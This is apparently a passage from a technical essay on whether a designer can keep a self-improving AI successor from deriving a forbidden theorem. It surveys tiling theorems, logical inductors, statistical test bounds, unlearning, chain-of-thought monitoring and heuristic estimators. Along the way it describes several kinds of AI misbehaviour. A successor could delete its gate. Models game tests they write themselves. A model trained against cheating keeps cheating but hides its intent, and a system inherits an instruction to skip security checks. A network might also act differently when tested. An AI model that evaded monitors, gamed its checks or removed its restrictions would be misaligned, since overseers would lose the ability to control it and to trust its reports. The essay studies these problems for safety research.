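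The first theorem is about UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once. The theorem assumes *policy fairness*, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. A policy with self-edits then has the same expected utility as its counterpart without them, so the agent never strictly prefers to edit itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that works out every future choice in one calculation never has to trust a later self that it cannot predict.

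UDT 1.0 chooses an action for each observation separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a button twice without remembering the first press, though it knows which attempt it is on. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other attempt, it presses red on this one too. The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each action in that policy is also at least as good as the agent's own. Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable.

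Their third theorem replaces it with five narrower assumptions. Let m be an edit that makes the agent take action c in some other situation s. The proof shows that m is worth no more than the best action that is not an edit:

1. *Limited self-modification* means that m changes only what the agent does in s, and that c is not another edit.
2. By *fine-grained fairness*, m is worth the same as pretending to do m when the agent would take c in s anyway.
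3. This is worth no more than the best possible pair, which consists of an action now that is not an edit and an action in s.
4. By *faith in joint argmax*, the agent expects to do at least this well if it leaves the choice in s to a procedure that selects the second half of the best pair, without knowing which action that is.
5. By *action coordination*, the agent would select the same action if it considered s alone.
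6. By *knowledge of decision procedure*, the agent knows that it will choose in this way. It can therefore get the value of the best pair just by taking the best action now and leaving the choice in s to itself.

The agent knows how it will choose in s but not what, as Vingean reflection requires. But faith in joint argmax is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They describe their results as mathematical sketches. An appendix gives a fourth theorem, a variant that assumes learning what the agent does in one situation never changes its best action in another.

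The conclusion is also weaker than the mathematician needs. A successor with no strict preference for editing itself may be indifferent, and could then delete the gate. In this model, an edit can change which available action the agent takes but can't make a new action available. If the gate makes it impossible to write φ, deleting the gate makes that action available, so the theorems don't cover the deletion.

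### Why an inference restriction is unfair

Fairness assumptions are needed because no agent could be stable in a world that punished it for staying as it was. Demski and colleagues say it would be fair to punish an agent for walking east, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, the fair problems for an updateless theory are those where the payoff depends on how the agent would behave given any possible input.

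An inference restriction is unfair in this sense. Two successors could publish the same theorems and choose the same projects, even though one of them has proved φ in its working space and erased the proof. Policy fairness requires them to have the same utility, but the mathematician's penalty lowers the utility of the one that proved φ. The theorems that assume fairness therefore do not apply to a successor with this penalty. They may apply if she removes it, but then the successor has no objection to deriving φ.

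She could try to repair this by counting each inference as an action. Writing φ to memory would then be an action like walking east, and the successor's utility could depend on it without violating fairness. The successor would be able to write φ but would prefer not to, so the theorems would no longer exclude an edit on the grounds that it adds a new option. An edit that led the successor to write φ later would incur the same penalty as writing φ directly, so the successor would have no reason to prefer the edit.

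This works for lines written to memory, but not for every step of thought. A UDT agent chooses an action by estimating the expected utility of each option, and these estimates are themselves inferences. If each inference is an action, the agent has to choose whether to make it, which requires further estimates and choices. The designer must exempt some reasoning from the rule to stop this regress. The successor could then derive φ while estimating the value of a project, just as `propose` could derive it outside memory.

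Another problem with the repair is that the third theorem covers only edits that change what the successor does in a single situation, whereas removing a ban on φ changes what it does in every situation where φ might come up. Demski and colleagues expect later theorems to relax this limit but not remove it, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of an edit that changes infinitely many choices.

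Their plans for agents with limited computing power weigh against the repair, because they treat the agent's entire list of beliefs as its observation. Such an agent decides what to do if it finds itself believing φ, but it doesn't choose whether to believe φ.

### Dropping the omniscience assumption

The third theorem requires the agent to know the value of a choice it has not yet worked out. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, from June 2026, tries to replace this requirement with learning. It first shows that if the agent's estimate of that value is too low by at most ε, the agent prefers an edit by at most ε. The paper then considers an agent that improves its estimates over many rounds, and proves that the average error per round approaches zero.

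An average can approach zero while errors continue forever. Suppose the successor prefers to delete the gate only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This happens in 20 of the first million rounds, and the proportion keeps falling. An agent that wants good results over the long run could tolerate this, but the mathematician's restriction fails the first time the successor writes φ.

The new proof still assumes fine-grained fairness and the limit on edits. It also requires either special conditions on how the values of different choices are related or a commitment by the agent to explore. An exploring agent tries every combination of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. If writing φ counts as an action, this commitment guarantees that the successor will write φ.

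The proof also assumes that the agent uses the same system for estimating probabilities before and after an edit. It does not address a successor that has its own system, as a separately built program normally would.

### Withholding φ from a logical inductor

The June 2026 work builds on *logical inductors*, which assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and improve them as they compute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes them as a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price is the probability the reasoner assigns to that sentence. A separate process supplies proved theorems over time. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose daily computing time grows only polynomially can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

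Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs, in the sense that they expect their later judgments to be accurate. On average, they also don't expect their probabilities to rise or fall, but *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that a reasoner could have this second property without trusting its future beliefs. It might give a sentence φ a probability of 0.5 and expect to become certain of φ or of its negation with equal chances, yet believe that its later certainty will be mistaken. The trust that logical inductors learn is close to the condition under which Skyrms extends Good's theorem to pure thought, so an agent that relied on a logical inductor would usually see value in thinking about φ.

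The designer can't keep a logical inductor ignorant of a theorem by withholding it if the theorem follows from others she supplies. Suppose she supplies ψ and ψ → φ but withholds φ. Every assignment of true and false that fits the supplied theorems makes φ true. If the price of φ settled at 95 cents, a trader could buy one share every day, and each would be worth $1 under all the remaining assignments. The trader would make 5 cents a day without limit, which the definition of a logical inductor forbids, so the price must approach $1.

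The same argument rules out any lower ceiling on the price. If the designer imposed one anyway, the reasoner would no longer be a logical inductor, and she could not count on its other properties, including its trust in its future beliefs. She has some time before the price gets close to $1, but Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the long run and give little indication of how soon.

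The outcome is different if the missing step is not propositional, that is, if it depends on more than "and", "or", "not" and "if". Suppose the designer supplies the theorem that every program of a certain kind breaks the cipher, and φ says that one particular program of that kind does. A logical inductor treats the general theorem as a single unit, so to derive φ from it, the inductor needs a logical axiom stating that if the claim holds for all such programs, it holds for this one. *Logical Induction* notes that the process has to supply these axioms along with the theorems of arithmetic.

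If she withholds the axiom and every other route to φ, some assignment fits everything she has supplied but makes φ false, so the probability of φ settles strictly below 1. This follows from *non-dogmatism*, a property that keeps a logical inductor from becoming certain of anything the supplied theorems leave undecided. But non-dogmatism doesn't guarantee that the probability stays low, and it could settle at 0.999.

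The successor can still take a withheld axiom as a hypothesis. A logical inductor that conditions on a new axiom behaves like one that has received it, so its probability for φ given the axiom approaches 1. The designer would also have to find every route to φ to block them all. If the supplied theorems are enough to derive every theorem of Peano arithmetic, and φ is one of those theorems, no step is missing and the probability of φ approaches 1.

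### Trusting only what it can simulate

Sam Eisenstat proved a restricted tiling result for an agent that uses a logical inductor to make decisions. The agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, and a fixed formula determines the utility of the whole sequence. At each step it takes the action with the higher estimated utility. Eisenstat showed that the agent eventually stops expecting to gain from letting a fast algorithm choose for the next k steps, where k is fixed.

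The theorem assumes that the agent values "whatever I choose" as highly as the best specific action, even if something else chose its recent actions. This assumption fails in an environment that predicts the agent's choice and penalises it. Extending the result from a fixed number of steps k to a growing number is also hard, because the agent has to trust itself at every step, and small doubts can add up before they disappear.

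A more serious objection is that the agent trusts itself only in comparison with processes it can simulate. The proof relies on computing the rival algorithm's actions in advance, so these cannot depend on the agent's own future probabilities. A version of the successor without a gate would reason at least as well as the successor, so the successor could not simulate it this way. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the successor would hand control to that version.

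Eisenstat has also proposed *Bayesian logical induction*, which would let a UDT agent treat changes in its beliefs as observations. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this proposal, with some further conditions, will lead to a more realistic tiling theorem, but they did not prove one.

### Choosing not to know

A reasoner can sometimes do better by not learning a mathematical fact. Suppose Omega asks the successor to agree to pay $10 if φ turns out to be true. If φ turns out to be false, Omega pays the successor $100, but only if it would also have agreed had φ been true. A successor that gives φ a probability of one half should agree, since the deal has an expected value of $45. A successor that investigates first would refuse if φ were true, so it gets nothing whether φ is true or false.

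Knowledge can also be a disadvantage against a rival who anticipates it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who watches the other car and swerves when necessary gives the other driver a reason to keep going. Refusing to look removes that reason, but if both drivers refuse, they will crash.

But an updateless successor could benefit from Omega's deal even after proving φ. It would still agree, because it does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. It could use the proof to choose project A and still honour the agreement. The mathematician wants the proof not to exist, but updateless reasoning gives the successor no reason to avoid proving φ, only a reason to act in some dealings as though it hadn't.

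Even the reason to disregard a fact depends on the other party. In a variant of the coin game, Demski and colleagues give the coin an unknown bias and let the agent watch some practice flips. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice flips it actually saw, the agent should use them, and pay when its estimated probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over every set of practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. A designer who relied on such incentives would need to know whom her successor will deal with and how they will predict its behavior.

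A defender of chosen ignorance can reply that a successor which has already proved φ may be unable to set it aside, because knowledge of φ can influence its reasoning about when to ignore φ. The successor would therefore have to settle its policy before it learned much. But Demski and colleagues warn that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, since it has not yet had time to make them coherent. A policy on φ chosen that early will be close to arbitrary, but a successor that waits for better judgment may prove φ first.

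## Judging a successor when proof is not available

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. If `propose` is such a network, the mathematician's proof about her gate still holds, because it covers every possible `propose`. But she has no proof that the network will leave the gate alone, keep φ out of its working space, or pass the restriction on to a network it trains. She has to rely on weaker evidence for these points.

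### What a clean test record proves

Suppose she runs the network 3,000 times on typical problems and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. She can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, n trials without a violation give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n.

A rate of 0.1% is the highest the tests leave open, not the most likely one. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 uses is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If she initially treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after n clean trials the chance that the next m uses are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the next 1,000 uses, that is 75%. For another run as long as the clean record itself, it is only about 50%. To keep the chance of any violation in a million uses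 below 1%, even at the highest rate the tests leave open, she would need about 300 million clean trials.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use. Because trials have a time limit, one that finds no problems may have ended too soon. A network that can tell a test from real work may also behave differently when tested.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each trial by estimating the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so the method can forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested. But the forecast depends on near misses in the test data. If the successor can infer φ only after proving some key lemma, there may be no near misses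 before then.

### Failure rates over many generations

If each generation has a 99% chance of keeping the restriction, the chance that 100 generations all keep it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Let δₙ be the probability that generation n breaks the restriction, given that all earlier generations kept it. The chance that the first N generations keep it is then

(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)…(1 − δ_N).

If no δₙ equals 1, this product stays above some positive number exactly when the sum δ₁ + δ₂ + … is finite. Since 1 − δ is never more than e^(−δ), the product is at most e raised to minus the sum, so it shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, then from some generation on, the remaining δₙ add up to less than ½. The chance that any of those later generations fails is at most that total, so they all succeed with a probability of at least ½. The finitely many earlier generations each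 have a positive chance of success, so including them still keeps the product above some positive number.

| Chance that generation n fails | All of the first 100 succeed | All of the first 1,000 succeed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1/(n + 1) | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/(n + 1)² | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The second row shows that failure rates must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite, so steady improvement alone is not enough. A designer who wants the total risk to stay below 1% could allow generation n a failure rate of 0.01/[n(n + 1)], since these rates add up to 0.01. But to confirm that rate with 95% confidence, she would need about 300n(n + 1) trials without a failure, each covering a generation's whole working life. That is 600 trials for the first generation and about 3 million for the hundredth. The proof about exact copies of the gate does not require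 these trials, because it covers every generation at once.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) use the same schedule in *Statistical Gödel Machines* to replace the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests. Before test k, their system freezes the candidate update and sets aside an error allowance of δ/[k(k + 1)]. It adopts the update only if fresh data show, within that allowance, that the update scores higher on average than the current version. The chance of ever adopting an update that isn't an improvement is then at most δ. They also simulated 2,000 runs, each with 40 proposed changes to a numerical integration program. A rule that adopted any change that looked better on eight sample tasks adopted at least one non-improvement in 76.5% of the runs.

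Their method stays practical because the sample it needs grows only logarithmically as the allowance shrinks. With δ = 0.05, their formula implies that about 240,000 comparisons are enough at the first test to detect a gain of one percentage point with 90% probability, and about 500,000 at the hundredth. The mathematician can't keep her sample small in the same way, because their allowance is the chance of a misleading test result, whereas she needs the successor's own failure rate to shrink. Even if an update raises the average score, the successor can still write φ once.

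*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies which checks can keep the sum of the failure rates finite and still accept safe changes forever. A classifier, which judges a proposed change by a few measured features, does badly if safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features. Suppose the scores of both kinds follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. To let through only one unsafe change in a million, the classifier's threshold must be so high that only about 87 safe changes in a million pass. A verifier that accepts only changes it can prove safe, and can do this for half of the safe ones, would accept 500,000 safe changes in a million and no unsafe ones.

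Scrivens built such a verifier for GPT-2, a small language model. It accepts any change too small to carry the model's behaviour across a safety boundary. With 147,456 adjustable numbers, it accepted about 35% of the safe changes, but its guarantee relied on an estimate of how fast behaviour can change. When it used proven limits on that rate instead, the guarantee covered at most 17,408 numbers. The method also requires measuring how far the model's current behaviour is from a violation, and it is hard to see how to do that when the violation is deriving φ.

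A successor that grows without limit loses a more basic guarantee. Learning theory can ensure that a model that does well on enough examples will also do well on new ones from the same source, whatever that source is. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee exactly when the capacity (the range of patterns that can be fit) of all the models it could turn into has a fixed cap. A designer who wants the guarantee has to set the cap in advance, which also limits how much smarter the successor can become.

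### Tests that the successor writes for itself

An agent that keeps rewriting itself needs new tests faster than people can write them. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the agent writes its own tests. Seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could change both its program and the tests that scored it. The researchers then measured the final programs in hidden games with slightly different dynamics.

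In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, yet 15 of the 35 programs did worse than random play. GPT-5.5's Pong program passed all its tests but scored −21, the lowest possible score, in the hidden games. A model can produce this gap without cheating if it builds the same mistaken assumptions into its program and its tests, or tests only the situations the program handles well.

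Stricter rules for the tests did not help much. On the game Breakout, the researchers tried two rules separately: allowing only changes that made the tests stronger, and requiring each program to beat a trivial one. Under either rule, four of six models ended up worse than with no rule. The researchers then added a hidden check that compared each new program with the current one, returned only "accept" or "reject" to the model, and restored the old version after a rejection. All six models improved, and Gemini-3-Flash's average score rose from 7.9 to 30.0. When the researchers also showed the models the check's numerical scores, five of the six did worse than with the scores hidden.

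Guo and colleagues conclude that reliable self-improvement needs at least one acceptance signal that the agent does not control. But part of the benefit came just from restoring old versions. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of proposals, four models averaged 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when their own tests decided whether to keep the old version, and 15.4 with the hidden check. The outside signal accounted for about a fifth of the gain in that comparison. The hidden check also failed in one run, accepting a program whose score on the check rose from 12.7 to 14.2 while its true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

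An inequality in the same study gives a better reason to want outside evidence. Suppose that no event the agent can observe differs in probability by more than 10 percentage points between good and bad candidates. Then for any rule based on that evidence, the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection add up to at least 90%. More careful self-examination cannot bring that total below 90%, but new evidence can.

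For the mathematician, the outside check would be another gate, which would miss paraphrases and reveal something about her list with each rejection.

### Removing the knowledge from training

The designer could instead try to build a network that lacks the information needed to derive φ. She can filter the training data, or train the finished network to forget, which researchers call *unlearning*. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, but they could still use the information when it appeared in a prompt. Unlearning is usually less durable than filtering. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a few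 steps of further training can restore the knowledge.

Those experiments tested whether someone else could restore the missing knowledge. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer it. They trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then state that the city was Paris and answer further questions about it, although no training document identified it. Such inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models, but it shows that deleting every training document that states a fact may not prevent a model from learning it.

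Filtering is even less suited to theorems. A network that has never seen the results of a laboratory experiment may be unable to work them out, but the successor, like a logical inductor, could derive a theorem from the mathematics it needs for its work. If the designer removed every paper about the cipher, the successor would need a longer derivation of φ. This gives less protection the better the successor searches, and she is building it to search better than she does.

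### Limits passed on through training

A successor may build the next generation by training a new network on its outputs. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that such training can transmit traits that are invisible in the data. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on these sequences named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally did not appear when the two models came from different base models. So a restriction might pass unintentionally to a close copy but not to a new design. An unwanted trait could spread in the same way, and the designer could not detect it by reading the training data.

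Ignorance seems to transfer more reliably. Lee and colleagues trained fresh networks on the outputs of a model that had unlearned something. The new networks also lacked the knowledge and were harder to retrain on it, presumably because they had never had it. But this doesn't show whether a habit of *declining* to derive φ would transfer. If the mathematician's successor publishes its lemmas and omits φ, a network trained on those publications can learn the lemmas, but the publications contain no example of the refusal.

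A self-improving system can keep a bad instruction after the conditions that produced it are gone. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own method of improvement. Tampered benchmark tasks led the system to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. The experiment concerned written instructions rather than training, but it gives designers a reason to retest the limit on what a successor may infer in each generation, since good performance on other tasks won't show whether the successor still follows that limit.

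### What readable reasoning adds

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the transcript contains a derivation of φ, the designer knows the network has broken the rule, even if the gate later blocks the result. The network also uses the written steps as working memory, so a long derivation is more likely than a short one to leave evidence in the transcript.

A transcript without φ is much weaker evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints in questions and looked at cases where the hints changed the models' answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Suppose, as an illustration, that a successor which has inferred φ reveals it in 25% of transcripts. If the mathematician thought it 50% likely that the successor had inferred φ, a transcript without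 φ should lower that estimate only to 43%. If such a successor revealed φ in 99% of transcripts, the estimate would fall to 1%.

Networks can also infer things without writing any steps, as the model that identified Paris did. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small networks to solve problems by writing rows of meaningless dots before the answer. The networks failed when they had to answer immediately, without the dots. The extra computation took place inside the network, and the dots revealed nothing about it.

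Penalising the network whenever φ appears in its transcript could make matters worse. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model for transcripts that revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With heavy training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. A designer who wants transcripts to remain useful as evidence should therefore read them without training on what she finds, even though this gives up one way of enforcing the restriction.

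### Estimating without proof or sampling

Tests cover only a network's inputs and outputs, and proofs about its inner workings are usually infeasible. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for something in between, which they call a *heuristic argument*. Their first example starts from the fact that near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. It is far harder to determine how often x and x + 2 are both prime. If we know of no connection between the two events, we can treat them as independent and estimate that there are about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N.

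The estimate is *defeasible*, meaning that a further argument can overturn it. The same reasoning predicts just as many prime pairs x and x + 1, until someone notices that one of them is always even. Christiano and colleagues want a program called a *heuristic estimator* that takes a claim and a set of arguments and returns a probability. Like a proof checker, it would accept a proof if the arguments included one, but otherwise it would return a best guess.

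Analyzing a network's structure could help with events too rare to find by testing. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that flags an output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure this, but about three million are enough to measure the conditions separately.

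The mathematician could apply the same reasoning to two separate checks that would both have to miss φ only by assuming that the checks fail independently. That is a poor assumption when a capable successor is looking for a way past them, as the proof that fooled both Lean checkers showed.

### Why Löb's theorem may not apply

Löb's theorem applies to a theory that proves □A → A. An estimator could trust itself in a weaker sense, by raising its estimate of A when it learns that a good argument for A exists, even if it hasn't seen the argument. Christiano and colleagues point out that this does not require assigning a high probability to the implication "if there is a good argument for A, then A". Other arguments can outweigh the evidence that a good argument exists, so the estimator does not have the implication that Löb's proof depends on.

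They sketch how an estimator might support the consistency of its own axioms. ZFC proves that any finite set of its axioms is consistent, and it also proves that such a proof exists for every finite set. An estimator that found the existence of these proofs persuasive would conclude that every finite set is almost surely consistent. It would then conclude the same about ZFC as a whole, since a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms. A designer would then have an estimate, from within her own theory, of that theory's consistency, which the theory cannot prove.

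Christiano and colleagues describe this part of their paper as speculation. They also give an argument for the opposite conclusion. ZFC has infinitely many proofs, and if each had some independent chance of ending in a contradiction, one of them almost surely would. Without a working estimator, nobody can tell which argument its estimates would support.

### Reasons for doubt

The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have, but identifies no estimator that has them all. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, before any calculation, the best guess for the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120 is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Computing the digits one by one moves the guess up and down until it reaches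 the true value, 78, but the estimator should not have been able to predict that the guess would end up lower. The 2024 paper proves that, for one problem about products of correlated random quantities, even a simple type of estimator with a precise version of this property is *#P-hard* to compute, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

An estimate can also be confident and wrong. If we treat cubes as independent, we will predict with probability 1 that some positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³. None do, because of an algebraic relationship between large and small solutions that our estimate left out. The stated probability allows for bad luck, but not for arguments we have missed. Christiano and colleagues give a more worrying example in their 2022 paper: if we estimate the motion of many particles by assuming that they move independently, we will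 be completely wrong about any system in which complex life evolves. A network that has learned to reason may be more like such a system than like a box of gas.

The designer also cannot safely let the successor choose which heuristic arguments to present, as she could with proofs in proof-carrying code, because a selection of true heuristic arguments can mislead. Suppose a quantity is the sum of many terms, each +1 or −1. Someone who discloses only the positive terms can push the estimate far above the true total, even though every disclosure is correct.

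Letting two rivals take turns choosing what to disclose does not solve the problem. Suppose each term of an infinite sum is 2 with probability one third and −1 with probability two thirds, multiplied by a weight that shrinks along the series. For some rates of shrinking, the true total is almost surely finite, but the estimate grows without limit if the rivals disclose one term each per round, because the one arguing for a large total adds more each round than the other subtracts.

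Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center has worked towards a narrower goal. It conjectures that, for any network, an explanation of roughly the network's own size would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must work from the network's structure, though the center has not formally defined what that means. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this for one simple kind of untrained network with random settings, by calculating how averages, correlations and more complicated dependencies change from layer to layer. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods which look inside a network estimate the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling does, and that the team has since turned to theoretical work on simpler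 networks.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains the longer plan, which is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Such training might produce a model whose risk the estimator underestimates, so the plan calls for an estimator that stays accurate under deliberate attack. The plan also needs a reliable definition of the bad outcome. The mathematician can define "φ appears in memory" exactly, but not "the network has inferred φ".

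Even a perfect estimator could reveal what she wants to keep hidden. The argument for this is a short derivation, not a result from the literature. Suppose the successor has no gate and writes only what it can prove from true axioms. Then it writes φ only if φ is true, so φ is at least as likely to be true as the successor is to write it. If the estimated chance of its writing φ were 90%, she would learn that the attack on the cipher is at least 90% likely to work. She can avoid this by estimating only how likely the network is to tamper with the gate, as long as that estimate does not depend on whether φ has a proof.
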